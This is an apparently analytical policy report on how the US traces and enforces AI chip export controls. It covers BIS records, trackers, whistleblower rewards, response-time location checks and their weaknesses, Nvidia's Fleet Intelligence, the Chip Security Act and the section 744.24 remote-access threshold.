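BIS can require companies under US jurisdiction to produce their export records, and a grand jury can subpoena those records in a criminal case. In the Megaspeed investigation, the government asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed the following month, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Requesting sales records before the visit makes sense because inspectors cannot tell that servers are missing until they know how many the company bought.

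No single company has a full record of a chip's sales. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs through partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*, so investigators have to make a new request for records at each resale. If a company has no US presence, they usually need help from its government, though BIS can also threaten to cut off the company's supplies.

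Records are most useful for establishing what a seller knew, which a physical inspection rarely shows. A falsified purchase order may hide the real destination, but emails about the order can reveal that the sales staff had doubts, as emails did in the Georgia case.

Companies must keep records of export transactions for five years, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The deadline for bringing an export case is also five years. David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, has asked Congress to extend that deadline to ten years, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. If Congress agreed but did not also extend the record-keeping period, a company could lawfully destroy its records while the government still had five years to bring a case.

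The November 2026 rule gives BIS some information without BIS having to demand it. Katten notes that US-headquartered companies are exempt from the rule's new country-based licences but must report monthly in return. These reports should help BIS notice when a company stops accounting for its servers, but they are the company's own statements, so BIS needs another way to verify them.

### Customs and trade data

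Customs officers can stop a suspicious shipment before it leaves the United States. In fiscal 2025 BIS recorded 705 detentions and 232 seizures across all the goods it controls. Officers rely heavily on the export declaration to choose what to open. In the Texas case, the alleged smugglers declared GPUs as generic computer parts, which gave officers little reason to open the boxes.

US declarations also cover only goods that leave the United States. If a factory in Taiwan ships a server to Malaysia, US law may apply to the sale, but no US customs officer sees the server and nobody files a US declaration. The US government then has to rely on Taiwanese or Malaysian data, or on the companies.

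Trade totals can suggest where to look, but they are easy to misread. A large share of Nvidia's revenue came from Singapore although few chips went there, and US lawmakers took this as a sign that the chips were moving on to China. Gao and Hawkins's *Malaysia to tighten controls over Nvidia chip flow on US pressure* reports the explanation from Nvidia and Singaporean officials that many customers handle billing centrally in Singapore while their chips go directly to other countries. This explanation is plausible, so the gap alone is weak evidence of smuggling.

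### Trackers in shipments

In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they considered likely to be diverted. Its unnamed sources described trackers in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers.

A tracker can record a shipment's route, which an end-use check cannot do. An officer who finds an empty rack in Kuala Lumpur doesn't know where the servers went. But if a tracker sends its position from Kuala Lumpur on Monday and from Shenzhen on Friday, investigators can follow the package and know which warehouses and freight companies to ask about. Trackers work only on shipments the authorities already suspect, and someone has to reach the goods before they leave.

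Smugglers can search for trackers, a metal container can block the signal, and the battery eventually runs out. Repacking is a particular problem for trackers hidden in packaging. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, a logistics company moved the servers into unmarked boxes before sending them to China. A tracker in the original packaging would have led investigators only as far as the place where the repacking happened, while one inside a server would have travelled further, until a technician opened the case. Investigators would still have had to find out who ordered the diversion.

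### Informants and rewards

Someone who took part in a deal may know who the real customer was and why the paperwork named someone else, and can warn the authorities before the servers ship. Singapore's investigation of Dell and Supermicro servers sent to Malaysia began with an anonymous tip, according to Profit's *Singapore probes Nvidia chip shipments to Malaysia as U.S. tightens export controls* (2025). In the Georgia case, the tip came from the suppliers. A tip is rarely enough for a prosecution, since the informant may be repeating a rumour or trying to hurt a competitor, but investigators can use the tip to decide which records to demand and which warehouse to visit.

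Employees who report their employer risk losing their jobs. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) would set up a BIS programme to reward and protect them. Under the House version, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a whistleblower whose original information led to a collected fine of more than $1 million would receive 10% to 30% of it. People who are not US citizens would be eligible, which matters because much of the evidence is in Asia. The House version would also let employees sue employers that retaliate and require BIS to open a public portal for tips.

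Under the bill, a whistleblower could have received between $9.5 million and $28.5 million for reporting the violations that led BIS to fine Cadence, the chip-design software company, $95 million. But the award depends on the government collecting the money, so someone who exposed a shell company with an empty bank account might get nothing. The bill would therefore encourage reports about established companies, such as large server integrators, more than about the small intermediaries who appear in most of the criminal cases.

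The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 20 May 2026 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Senators replaced its full text on the floor that day (Congress.wiki, 2026), so its terms may differ from those of the House version. The bill was pending in the House in June (law firm site whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026). In July, Representative Julie Johnson, a sponsor of the House version, questioned the head of BIS about the lack of whistleblower protections (Office of Rep. Julie Johnson, *Johnson in Committee*, 2026). The bill will lapse unless both houses pass the same text before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

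### Officers, money and checks

BIS's enforcement unit is small but growing. In the table, the 2025 funding figure comes from congressional testimony by Peters (2026), and the number of officers abroad in June 2025 comes from Axios' coverage of an earlier hearing, *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The other figures come from congressional testimony by Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026).

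| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement funding | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | Not given | 299 | 669 |
| Officers stationed abroad | 12 | 25 | 65 |

The 2025 count covers export control officers, the BIS staff at US embassies and consulates who carry out most end-use checks. Kessler's later figures are for "enforcement officials", which may be a broader group. BIS as a whole has $235 million for fiscal 2026 and asked for $450 million for 2027, according to Mondaq. Congress decides how much of that request to fund.

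Officers abroad carried out about 88% of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025. If 12 officers were in place all year, each completed about 135 checks, or roughly one every two working days, including travel and paperwork. At that rate, 25 officers could make about 3,400 checks a year, and 65 could make about 8,800. They would manage fewer if they had to switch on a sample of servers at every site.

BIS does not say how many of the checks concerned AI chips. Its officers cover everything under the EAR, and the convictions it lists for the year include cases about firearms for Mexico, aircraft parts for Venezuela and a machine tool for Russia. AI chips could account for a small share of the checks.

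BIS also does not compare its checks with the number of AI servers shipped. The almost 900,000 AI chips approved for China in six months would fill about 110,000 servers with eight chips each. That is about 60 servers for every check BIS made in fiscal 2025 on any product in any country. The approved chips may not all have shipped, and the figure excludes chips for other countries.

The task is more manageable than the ratio suggests, because AI servers tend to be concentrated in large data centres. If every site held 2,107 servers, as in the inspection mentioned above, about 52 visits would cover all 110,000. BIS could plausibly visit every large foreign data centre with US chips once a year if the host governments agreed. Small orders are harder to cover. A smuggler who splits 2,000 servers among 50 shell companies creates 50 addresses to visit, and the servers may be at each for only a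 few days.

### Is BIS too small for the task?

The agency's critics and its own leaders largely agree that it is too small. Kessler told Congress that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that the unit should be orders of magnitude larger. Peters said that violators exploit its small staff by diverting more goods through more complex networks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, supports the budget request and adds that BIS's computer systems are long overdue for modernisation. Better systems could matter as much as the number of agents, since much of the work is comparing sales records, declarations and company registers.

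Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argues that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The 2025 figures seem to support him, since Peters reports $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, more than three times what enforcement cost. But the Cadence settlement alone provided $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties, so civil penalties would be much lower in a year without such a case. Fines are also a poor reason to hire people for end-use checks, which are most valuable when they prevent a violation and so produce no fine.

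The critics doubt that BIS uses its existing staff well. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a July letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that the Commerce Department as a whole had lost roughly 20% of its staff, and she asked how many people had left BIS. She also complained that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, and cited a Reuters report that it had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. If that report is right, more inspectors would not have solved the problem, because the government had already identified the companies and chosen not to act.

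In *Mind the Gap*, Powers (2026) criticises BIS for stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry. This matters for tracing because suppliers often see a suspicious order first. BIS reports that it answered 35,516 inquiries from exporters in fiscal 2025, 4,755 more than the year before. Those were mainly companies asking about the rules, so the figure doesn't show how often BIS asks companies what they have noticed.

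The government responds to such criticism by citing its results. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments stated that "proactive monitoring" had identified suspicious activity at Megaspeed in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. They also cited the 17 defendants charged in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations. If the account is accurate, BIS found one of the largest suspected cases on its own, a year before it visited the company. The departments did not explain what the monitoring involved, so outsiders cannot judge whether it would detect future cases. Senator Maria Cantwell argues that the Commerce Department then delayed restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings.

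BIS's reported civil and criminal penalties also rose, from $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. Indictments, which one large settlement cannot distort, rose from 112 to 162. Neither figure is specific to AI chips. The rise in indictments also doesn't show whether BIS is catching a larger share of smuggling, because there may have been more smuggling to find.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises the question of how the government will measure success under the new rule. BIS could use end-use checks to do this if it chose some of them at random. If it checked 200 randomly chosen deliveries of AI servers and found the servers missing in 10, the estimated diversion rate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. This would be a much firmer basis than the detection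 rates that researchers now have to guess. BIS targets its checks at suspicious buyers, which is sensible for catching smugglers, but the results cannot be used to estimate the diversion rate among other buyers.

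## Could chips report their own location?

In several smuggling cases, investigators worked out a server's route from shipping and payment records months or years after it was shipped. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to authorise chips over 5G mobile networks, points out that the chips themselves reported nothing. Recent AI chips could shorten this delay, because each contains a secret key that lets it prove its identity over a network. If a chip answers a message sent from a known place quickly enough, it must be near that place.

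### How response time limits distance

The check needs a trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server. The landmark sends the chip a random number, called the challenge. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The landmark then verifies the signature and records how long the exchange took. The chip can't prepare its answer in advance because the number is random, and no other machine should be able to answer for it because only this chip has the key.

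Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. This sets the greatest possible distance between the chip and the landmark:

Maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

The formula halves the time because the signal travels out and back. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away (½ × 0.010 s × 200,000 km/s). Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to that limit.

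Real networks are slower than this because cables take detours, routers delay traffic and the chip needs time to sign. Suppose a chip in the Malaysian state of Johor is 30 km from a landmark in Singapore. Light could make the round trip in 0.3 milliseconds, but if other delays bring the total to 10 milliseconds, the measurement shows only that the chip is within 1,000 km. This still rules out China, because even the Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. If congestion raises the round trip to 30 milliseconds, the limit becomes 3,000 km, which includes Hainan and Shenzhen.

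A slow reply therefore doesn't show that a chip is in China. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since network delays only add time. It can also compare results with other landmarks. Each result places the chip within a circle around that landmark, so the chip must be where the circles overlap.

Landmarks have to be closer together near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip is still in Vietnam, or at least outside China. Ordinary network delays could easily use up that time.

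### Ways to deceive a landmark

Smugglers cannot make a chip seem closer by sending its traffic through a proxy, an intermediate computer, because the detour lengthens the round trip. But Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that smugglers could shorten response times with high-speed connections and dark fibre, which is unused cable that a company can lease for itself.

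Whether that works depends on how the landmark converts time into distance. The formula above already assumes a straight cable with no stops, so better fibre can't break its limit. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another method, which estimates a chip's most likely location from past measurements. Suppose ordinary traffic in a region covers 50 km per millisecond of round trip. The system would then estimate that a chip replying in 20 milliseconds is 1,000 km away, although on a direct cable it could be 2,000 km away. This method is more precise for honest users but easier to cheat.

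Even the strict limit depends on the type of connection. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a smuggler using a chain of radio links could be 1,500 km away and still answer in 10 milliseconds. If a landmark subtracts an allowance for signing time, a smuggler who signs faster than the allowance can also be farther away, by 100 km for every millisecond saved.

Stealing the key is a more serious attack. A smuggler who extracted it could put it in a cheap computer next to the landmark, and that computer would answer every challenge while the chip worked in China. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that better physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than those that rely on existing chips. An attacker could also take over a landmark and report false times. Avellar and Grunewald propose a dense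 network of landmarks near high-risk countries and a central register that ties each chip to an address.

### Tests on existing chips

Avellar and Grunewald class the method as highly effective and report that researchers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100. The prototype shows that the exchange works on the chip, but not that the method would withstand a smuggler with months of access to the hardware.

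*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tests a way to identify rented GPUs whose built-in keys the user cannot reach. The method measures tiny differences in the response times of a chip's many processing blocks. This pattern serves as the chip's fingerprint, but somebody has to record it first. In the tests, a proxy did not reproduce the recorded chip's fingerprint.

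The study located a B200 to within 79 km and a V100, a much older Nvidia chip, to within 298 km. The difference came from the distance to the nearest usable landmark, not the age of the chip. At a signal speed of 200,000 km a second, these distances correspond to round trips of about 0.8 and 3 milliseconds. Either distance is small enough to tell Malaysia from China. But the study presents the method as a check on data centres that cooperate, with weaker guarantees than a protected key.

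### Other ways to locate a chip

Satellite positioning can be accurate to a few metres, but AI servers are usually inside buildings that block the signal, so each server would need a receiver connected to an antenna with a view of the sky. Whoever has the server can also feed the antenna a fake signal, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists protection against such spoofing as an unsolved research question.

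A network address is easier to collect, because every online server has one and databases match addresses to countries. It is also the easiest evidence to fake. A server in Shenzhen can send its traffic through a computer in Kuala Lumpur, so that it reaches the landmark from a Malaysian address. Measuring the delay could reveal the rerouting.

In on-site attestation, an inspector visits and has the chip sign a challenge. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using this to confirm serial numbers, since a dummy server with a copied label can't produce the signature.

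The same paper proposes random return requests. BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Removing a few chips would barely disrupt a data centre, because operators already replace about 0.45% of such GPUs a year, according to a study of 1,056 of them. However, a smuggler willing to risk customs could bring a single chip back in time, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours.

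| Method | Hardware | Software or firmware | Servers or sites | Chips already sold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | A protected signing key | An update that answers challenges | Several dozen landmarks, more near borders | Those with a suitable key, if the owner installs the update | Key theft |
| Satellite positioning | A receiver and antenna for each server | Software that signs and sends the position | One server to collect reports | Only with added hardware | Fake signals |
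| Network address | Nothing new | Software that contacts a server | One server to collect reports | Yes, if they are online | Proxies |
| On-site attestation | A protected signing key | Software that signs the inspector's challenge | None | Those with a suitable key | Covers only the day of the visit |
| Return request | Nothing new | None | Secure storage at embassies | Yes, if BIS knows who has them | The smuggler may bring the chip back |

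An update can add location checks to a chip already in use only if the chip's owner installs it. A legitimate data centre in Norway may agree, but the owner of a smuggled server in China has a strong reason to refuse. Location checks could therefore help prevent future diversion, but would reveal little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers may already have brought into China.

For stronger protection, a manufacturer could put the GPU and a separate security processor in a tamper-proof case that destroys the chip if someone opens it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this would take one to two years to develop, then another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. Fitting the cases would again require physical access to the chips.

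### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). The Decoder reports that the software estimates location from the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers rather than from satellite positioning. It is part of Fleet Intelligence, a service for monitoring data-centre GPUs that became generally available in May 2026.

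The data-centre operator switches it on by installing a small program, called an agent, on each server and enrolling the server with a code from Nvidia. The agent reads information such as power use, temperature, workload and errors. Nvidia says the agent is read-only and has made its source code public so that customers can see what it collects.

On Nvidia's two latest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the agent also has each GPU sign a report on its firmware and configuration. Nvidia compares the report with reference values every day or on request. This can show that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. The service does not offer this check for the Hopper generation, whose H100 and H200 chips are involved in most of the US prosecutions.

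The dashboard's location labels are weaker evidence. The dashboard groups servers into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country. In Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the operator assigns these zones by hand. In the later version described in Nvidia's *Inventory*, the agent supplies the label during enrolment, or the server appears as "Unassigned". Either way, an operator could label a server in Shenzhen "Malaysia". A delay measurement could contradict the label, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not explained how it will check locations for government audits.

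The agent sends its data to a cloud service run by Nvidia, which keeps the data for 365 days by default. Customers can view their own servers there and download reports. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. BIS has no announced direct access to the service, which Nvidia describes as a tool for customers to verify the identity and location of their hardware when BIS audits them.

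Fleet Intelligence began as a voluntary service. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to use it if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the service for all companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds". Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says it has disclosed no penalty for companies that don't comply.

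The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, roughly a ninth of the number the US government approved for sale to China in six months. Customers who volunteered are also unlikely to be smugglers.

If a smuggler unplugs an enrolled server, it disappears from the dashboard, and someone must find out why. Servers also stop reporting for legitimate reasons, such as hardware failure. At the replacement rate above, about 450 of 100,000 GPUs would leave service each year. Operators would need to prove that missing chips had really failed, because otherwise a smuggler could report sold chips as broken.

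Servers in transit or storage are a larger gap, because a chip can't respond to a challenge until someone installs it and connects it to a network. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, the buyer claimed to be keeping its servers in a warehouse. Boxed servers wouldn't have responded whether they were real or dummies, so a location rule would have exposed the swap only if it had also required the buyer to switch the servers on by a set date.

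### The Chip Security Act

Since 2025, the US Congress has considered making location checks compulsory. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025, with the Democrat Bill Foster among its sponsors. Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a Senate version.

As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips. According to the text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, exporters would have to add it before exporting a chip, reexporting it or transferring it within a foreign country. The requirement therefore would not cover a chip that stays with its owner abroad, but it could apply if the owner resells it.

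The bill would also require licence holders to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or moved it from its authorised location, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The department would then study further safeguards against misuse and theft.

Later drafts were more flexible. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July, would have accepted periodic audits at the buyer's site, certificates from US-headquartered companies that kept secure control of their chips, or location checks through a landmark server. A company might therefore comply with what is often described as a chip-tracking law by having auditors count its servers. A version that the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) published in August doubled the deadline to one year.

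The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* reports a 42-to-0 vote, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. The Lobby News lists no vote by the full House or Senate on the bill itself.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act instead attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US military policy. By November the Senate's version of the bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The version passed by the House had no comparable chip provisions (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026), so negotiators had to decide whether to keep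 the Senate's.

Congressional negotiators appear to have agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already consented when Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December 2026, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text, and both houses still had to pass the bill before the president could sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law.

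Eastland reports that the measure would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", so it may keep some of the flexibility of the July 2025 draft. The final deadline is unclear. If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, a 180-day deadline would fall in June 2027 and a one-year deadline in December 2027.

### Security, trust and cost

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group argued that chip tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible. Nvidia's plan to require its own tracking software weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible. The claim that it is untested is still partly right, because nobody has published a large trial in which skilled attackers tried to deceive the system.

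Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that a tracking system would give hackers a new way to attack chips and could reveal where sensitive data centres are. He adds that smugglers could route location checks through proxies or disable them. Proxies are a serious problem for checks based on network addresses, but much less so for checks based on response times, because a proxy slows the reply. Smugglers could disable the check, but the chip would then stop responding, which would serve as a warning if anyone followed it up.

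The risk to data centres depends on the design. Any software that communicates with an outside server can have flaws. Avellar and Grunewald would limit this software's connection to the rest of the chip, so that it could do little besides answer challenges. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a more private variant, in which the chip measures its own distance from a landmark and reveals only that it is in a permitted area.

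The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says checking response times protects privacy and doesn't enable government surveillance. That claim is fair for a distance check alone, which may only place a chip within a few hundred kilometres. It is less convincing for Fleet Intelligence, which also sends Nvidia data on how hard each GPU is working, something a cloud company may not want its supplier to know.

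Customers may also fear that the US government will later use the same channel to switch chips off. In July 2025, two months after the bill was introduced, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia's location software drew further scrutiny in Beijing that December, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025). Nvidia says its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors.

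Open-source, read-only software supports that reply, because customers can inspect the agent and see that it sends no commands to the GPU. They can't inspect every later firmware update as easily, and the bill's call for further safeguards gives them a reason to worry about future changes. Chinese distrust now costs Nvidia less than it did in 2025, since the company tells investors to expect no revenue from China. But Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, and buyers in other countries may share the concern.

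Supporters of the bill answer that location checks could increase sales abroad by letting BIS approve more exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without the checks, BIS has to choose between refusing exports to risky countries and accepting more smuggling. A Malaysian data centre that now needs a licence, for example, might accept monitoring in return for quicker approval. However, the bill as described does not require BIS to approve anything sooner.

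Cost is a weaker objection. Avellar and Grunewald put firmware development at under $1 million and a network of landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts setup and maintenance at less than $1 million over several years, with several dozen landmarks. Both cite the same 2024 study by Brass and Aarne, so the difference probably reflects which costs they include. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 38 eight-GPU servers at the price of $326,000 each estimated above.

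These sums leave out the work of data-centre staff. Some operators keep their servers off the public internet for security and would have to open a connection. Hoefer argues that honest companies would bear such burdens while smugglers avoided them. That is partly true of any compliance rule, but a smuggler who buys through a front company would also have to keep its chips responding from the right place every day, rather than just sign a certificate.

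### Who is using the chip?

A Chinese company can use a chip remotely while the chip stays where its licence allows. Suppose a data centre in Johor has 1,000 GPUs that all respond to a landmark server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds. Engineers in Beijing could log in and train a model on them, and every location check would still pass, because the checks only measure how far the chips are from the server.

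Fleet Intelligence might show that the GPUs were busy all month, but the user could be a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI company. A signed report doesn't identify the tenant either, since the GPU signs the same firmware details for any user. Hoefer gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might serve a US company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

This gap is large. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies get more than twice as much computing power from chips rented abroad as from smuggled ones, so even a location system that stopped all smuggling would not affect the larger source. Regulators need the data centre's customer records to find out who uses the rented chips.

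## When does renting out computing power need an export licence?

Under section 744.24 of the EAR, a foreign data centre now needs US approval before it starts renting large amounts of computing power to restricted-country companies, and its suppliers may need a licence to sell it more hardware. Until BIS added the section in the November 2026 rule, it generally did not treat renting out a chip as exporting it.

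### Renting before November 2026

Suppose engineers in Shanghai send data to a data centre in Norway, train a model there and download it, while the chips stay in Norway. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity in this way was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The advice covered only the computing. If the data centre's operator also let the engineers download controlled software, it would be exporting the software.

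Renting became more valuable to Chinese companies in 2023, when the headquarters control stopped them from buying the chips through foreign subsidiaries. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how companies from restricted countries could still rent computing power elsewhere, including in Southeast Asia.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would not have required an export licence, and it would not have covered a Malaysian company renting out its own Nvidia chips. It had no legal force as a proposal, and the reports on AI training also depended on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

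In May 2025, BIS announced a red flag for cloud providers that train AI models for Chinese companies. It applied to foreign providers, but according to Mondaq's summary, it concerned only training that might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It therefore did not clearly cover a Chinese retailer running a finished model.

In guidance reported in June 2026, BIS confirmed that it was still enforcing the headquarters control. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026), BIS added that, "until further notice", bona fide data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the EAR did not have to stop using or servicing their hardware because of the guidance. Many could have read this as permission to continue existing services.

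Congress considered giving BIS explicit power over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). BIS had argued for the bill, but it was still not law when WilmerHale discussed it on 18 November 2026. It will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

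### What section 744.24 asks of sellers

A seller needs a licence if it knows that its hardware is going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The section covers advanced chips, the servers containing them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The data centre can be in any foreign country, and WilmerHale notes that the section makes no exception for those run by US companies.

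No EAR licence exceptions are available. Sellers also can't use the de minimis rule, which exempts some foreign-made products from the EAR if they contain little controlled US content. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision because US-origin chips remain covered after a foreign company builds them into its own machine.

The threshold applies to the computing power the data centre provides, not to the size of the order. Suppose a Norwegian data centre already rents 1,000 H100s to Chinese companies. A distributor that knows this would need a licence to sell it even one more server. This seems to be true even if the new server is for a Norwegian bank, because the section, as quoted by the National Law Review, applies based on which data centre receives the server, not which customer uses it. A large Chinese tenant could therefore make it harder for a data centre to buy hardware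 for its other customers.

### How much hardware is 12 million TPP?

The limit in chips is the threshold divided by the TPP of one chip:

Number of chips = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP per chip

Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre can rent up to 757 H100s to restricted-country companies without exceeding the threshold. For the newer B200, the result is 333.3, so the limit is 333 chips. The National Law Review made similar calculations for other hardware, using approximate TPP figures.

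| Hardware | TPP per unit | Most units within the threshold | Fewest units above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 4 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 3 | 4 |

The threshold is low for a modern data centre. Forty-two eight-GPU B200 servers would exceed it. At the prices and power use estimated for OBON's order, they would cost about $14 million and draw about 0.6 MW before cooling. BIS's May 2025 guidance recommended extra scrutiny only for data centres that could run more than 10 MW of such servers, about 17 times as much. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have let many buyers receive more than twice the new threshold each year without a licence.

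TPP measures speed, not the total computing a customer does. If a Chinese company rents 800 H100s for one day, it uses 19,200 chip-hours and exceeds the threshold. If it rents 700 for a year, it uses about 6.1 million chip-hours, more than 300 times as many, but stays below the threshold.

The limit appears to apply to all restricted-country customers combined. WilmerHale read the rule as counting the access that covered companies receive at a data centre, so three unrelated Chinese start-ups with 300 H100s each would exceed the limit. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another, which might give a provider an argument for counting each customer separately, though relying on it would be risky. It is also unclear how to count a customer who shares a pool of chips with others and never has them all at once. Morrison Foerster advise companies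 to raise the counting method in their comments to BIS.

### Splitting capacity between two sites

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between two buildings, because the section adds together the computing power of "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, the computing power of two sites in Norway and Finland could be counted together if a company rents out H100s at both to Chinese customers and its software sends each job to whichever site has free chips.

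| Site | H100s rented to Chinese companies | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 500 | 7,916,000 |
| Finland | 400 | 6,332,800 |
| Both | 900 | 14,248,800 |

Each site is below the threshold, but together they exceed it by more than 2 million TPP. A seller that knows about the arrangement needs a licence to supply either site. This applies even if the sites are linked only over ordinary digital networks.

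If the sites share no workloads, the text seems to count them separately, but the operator would then lose much of the benefit of a large cluster. A harder case is a customer who rents 500 H100s from one company and 400 from another, then uses its own software to divide work between them. Each company may be unaware of the other rental, and it isn't clear whether the customer's software makes their data centres "linked".

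### The customer's own customers

The section covers access "to or for" a restricted-country company, so renting through an intermediary doesn't remove the need for a licence. BIS, as quoted by Holland & Knight, includes customers from unrestricted countries that train AI models for a restricted-country company, take part in the training or provide models to such a company. If a Singaporean consultancy rents 400 B200s in Norway to train a model for a Chinese carmaker, the Norwegian data centre is providing 14.4 million TPP for the carmaker.

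The wording about providing models could apply broadly. Suppose a French company rents the same chips, trains a model for sale worldwide and then sells access to a Chinese bank that accounts for a tiny part of its business. BIS may not intend to treat the whole cluster as serving the bank, but the passage that Holland & Knight quote includes no minimum share.

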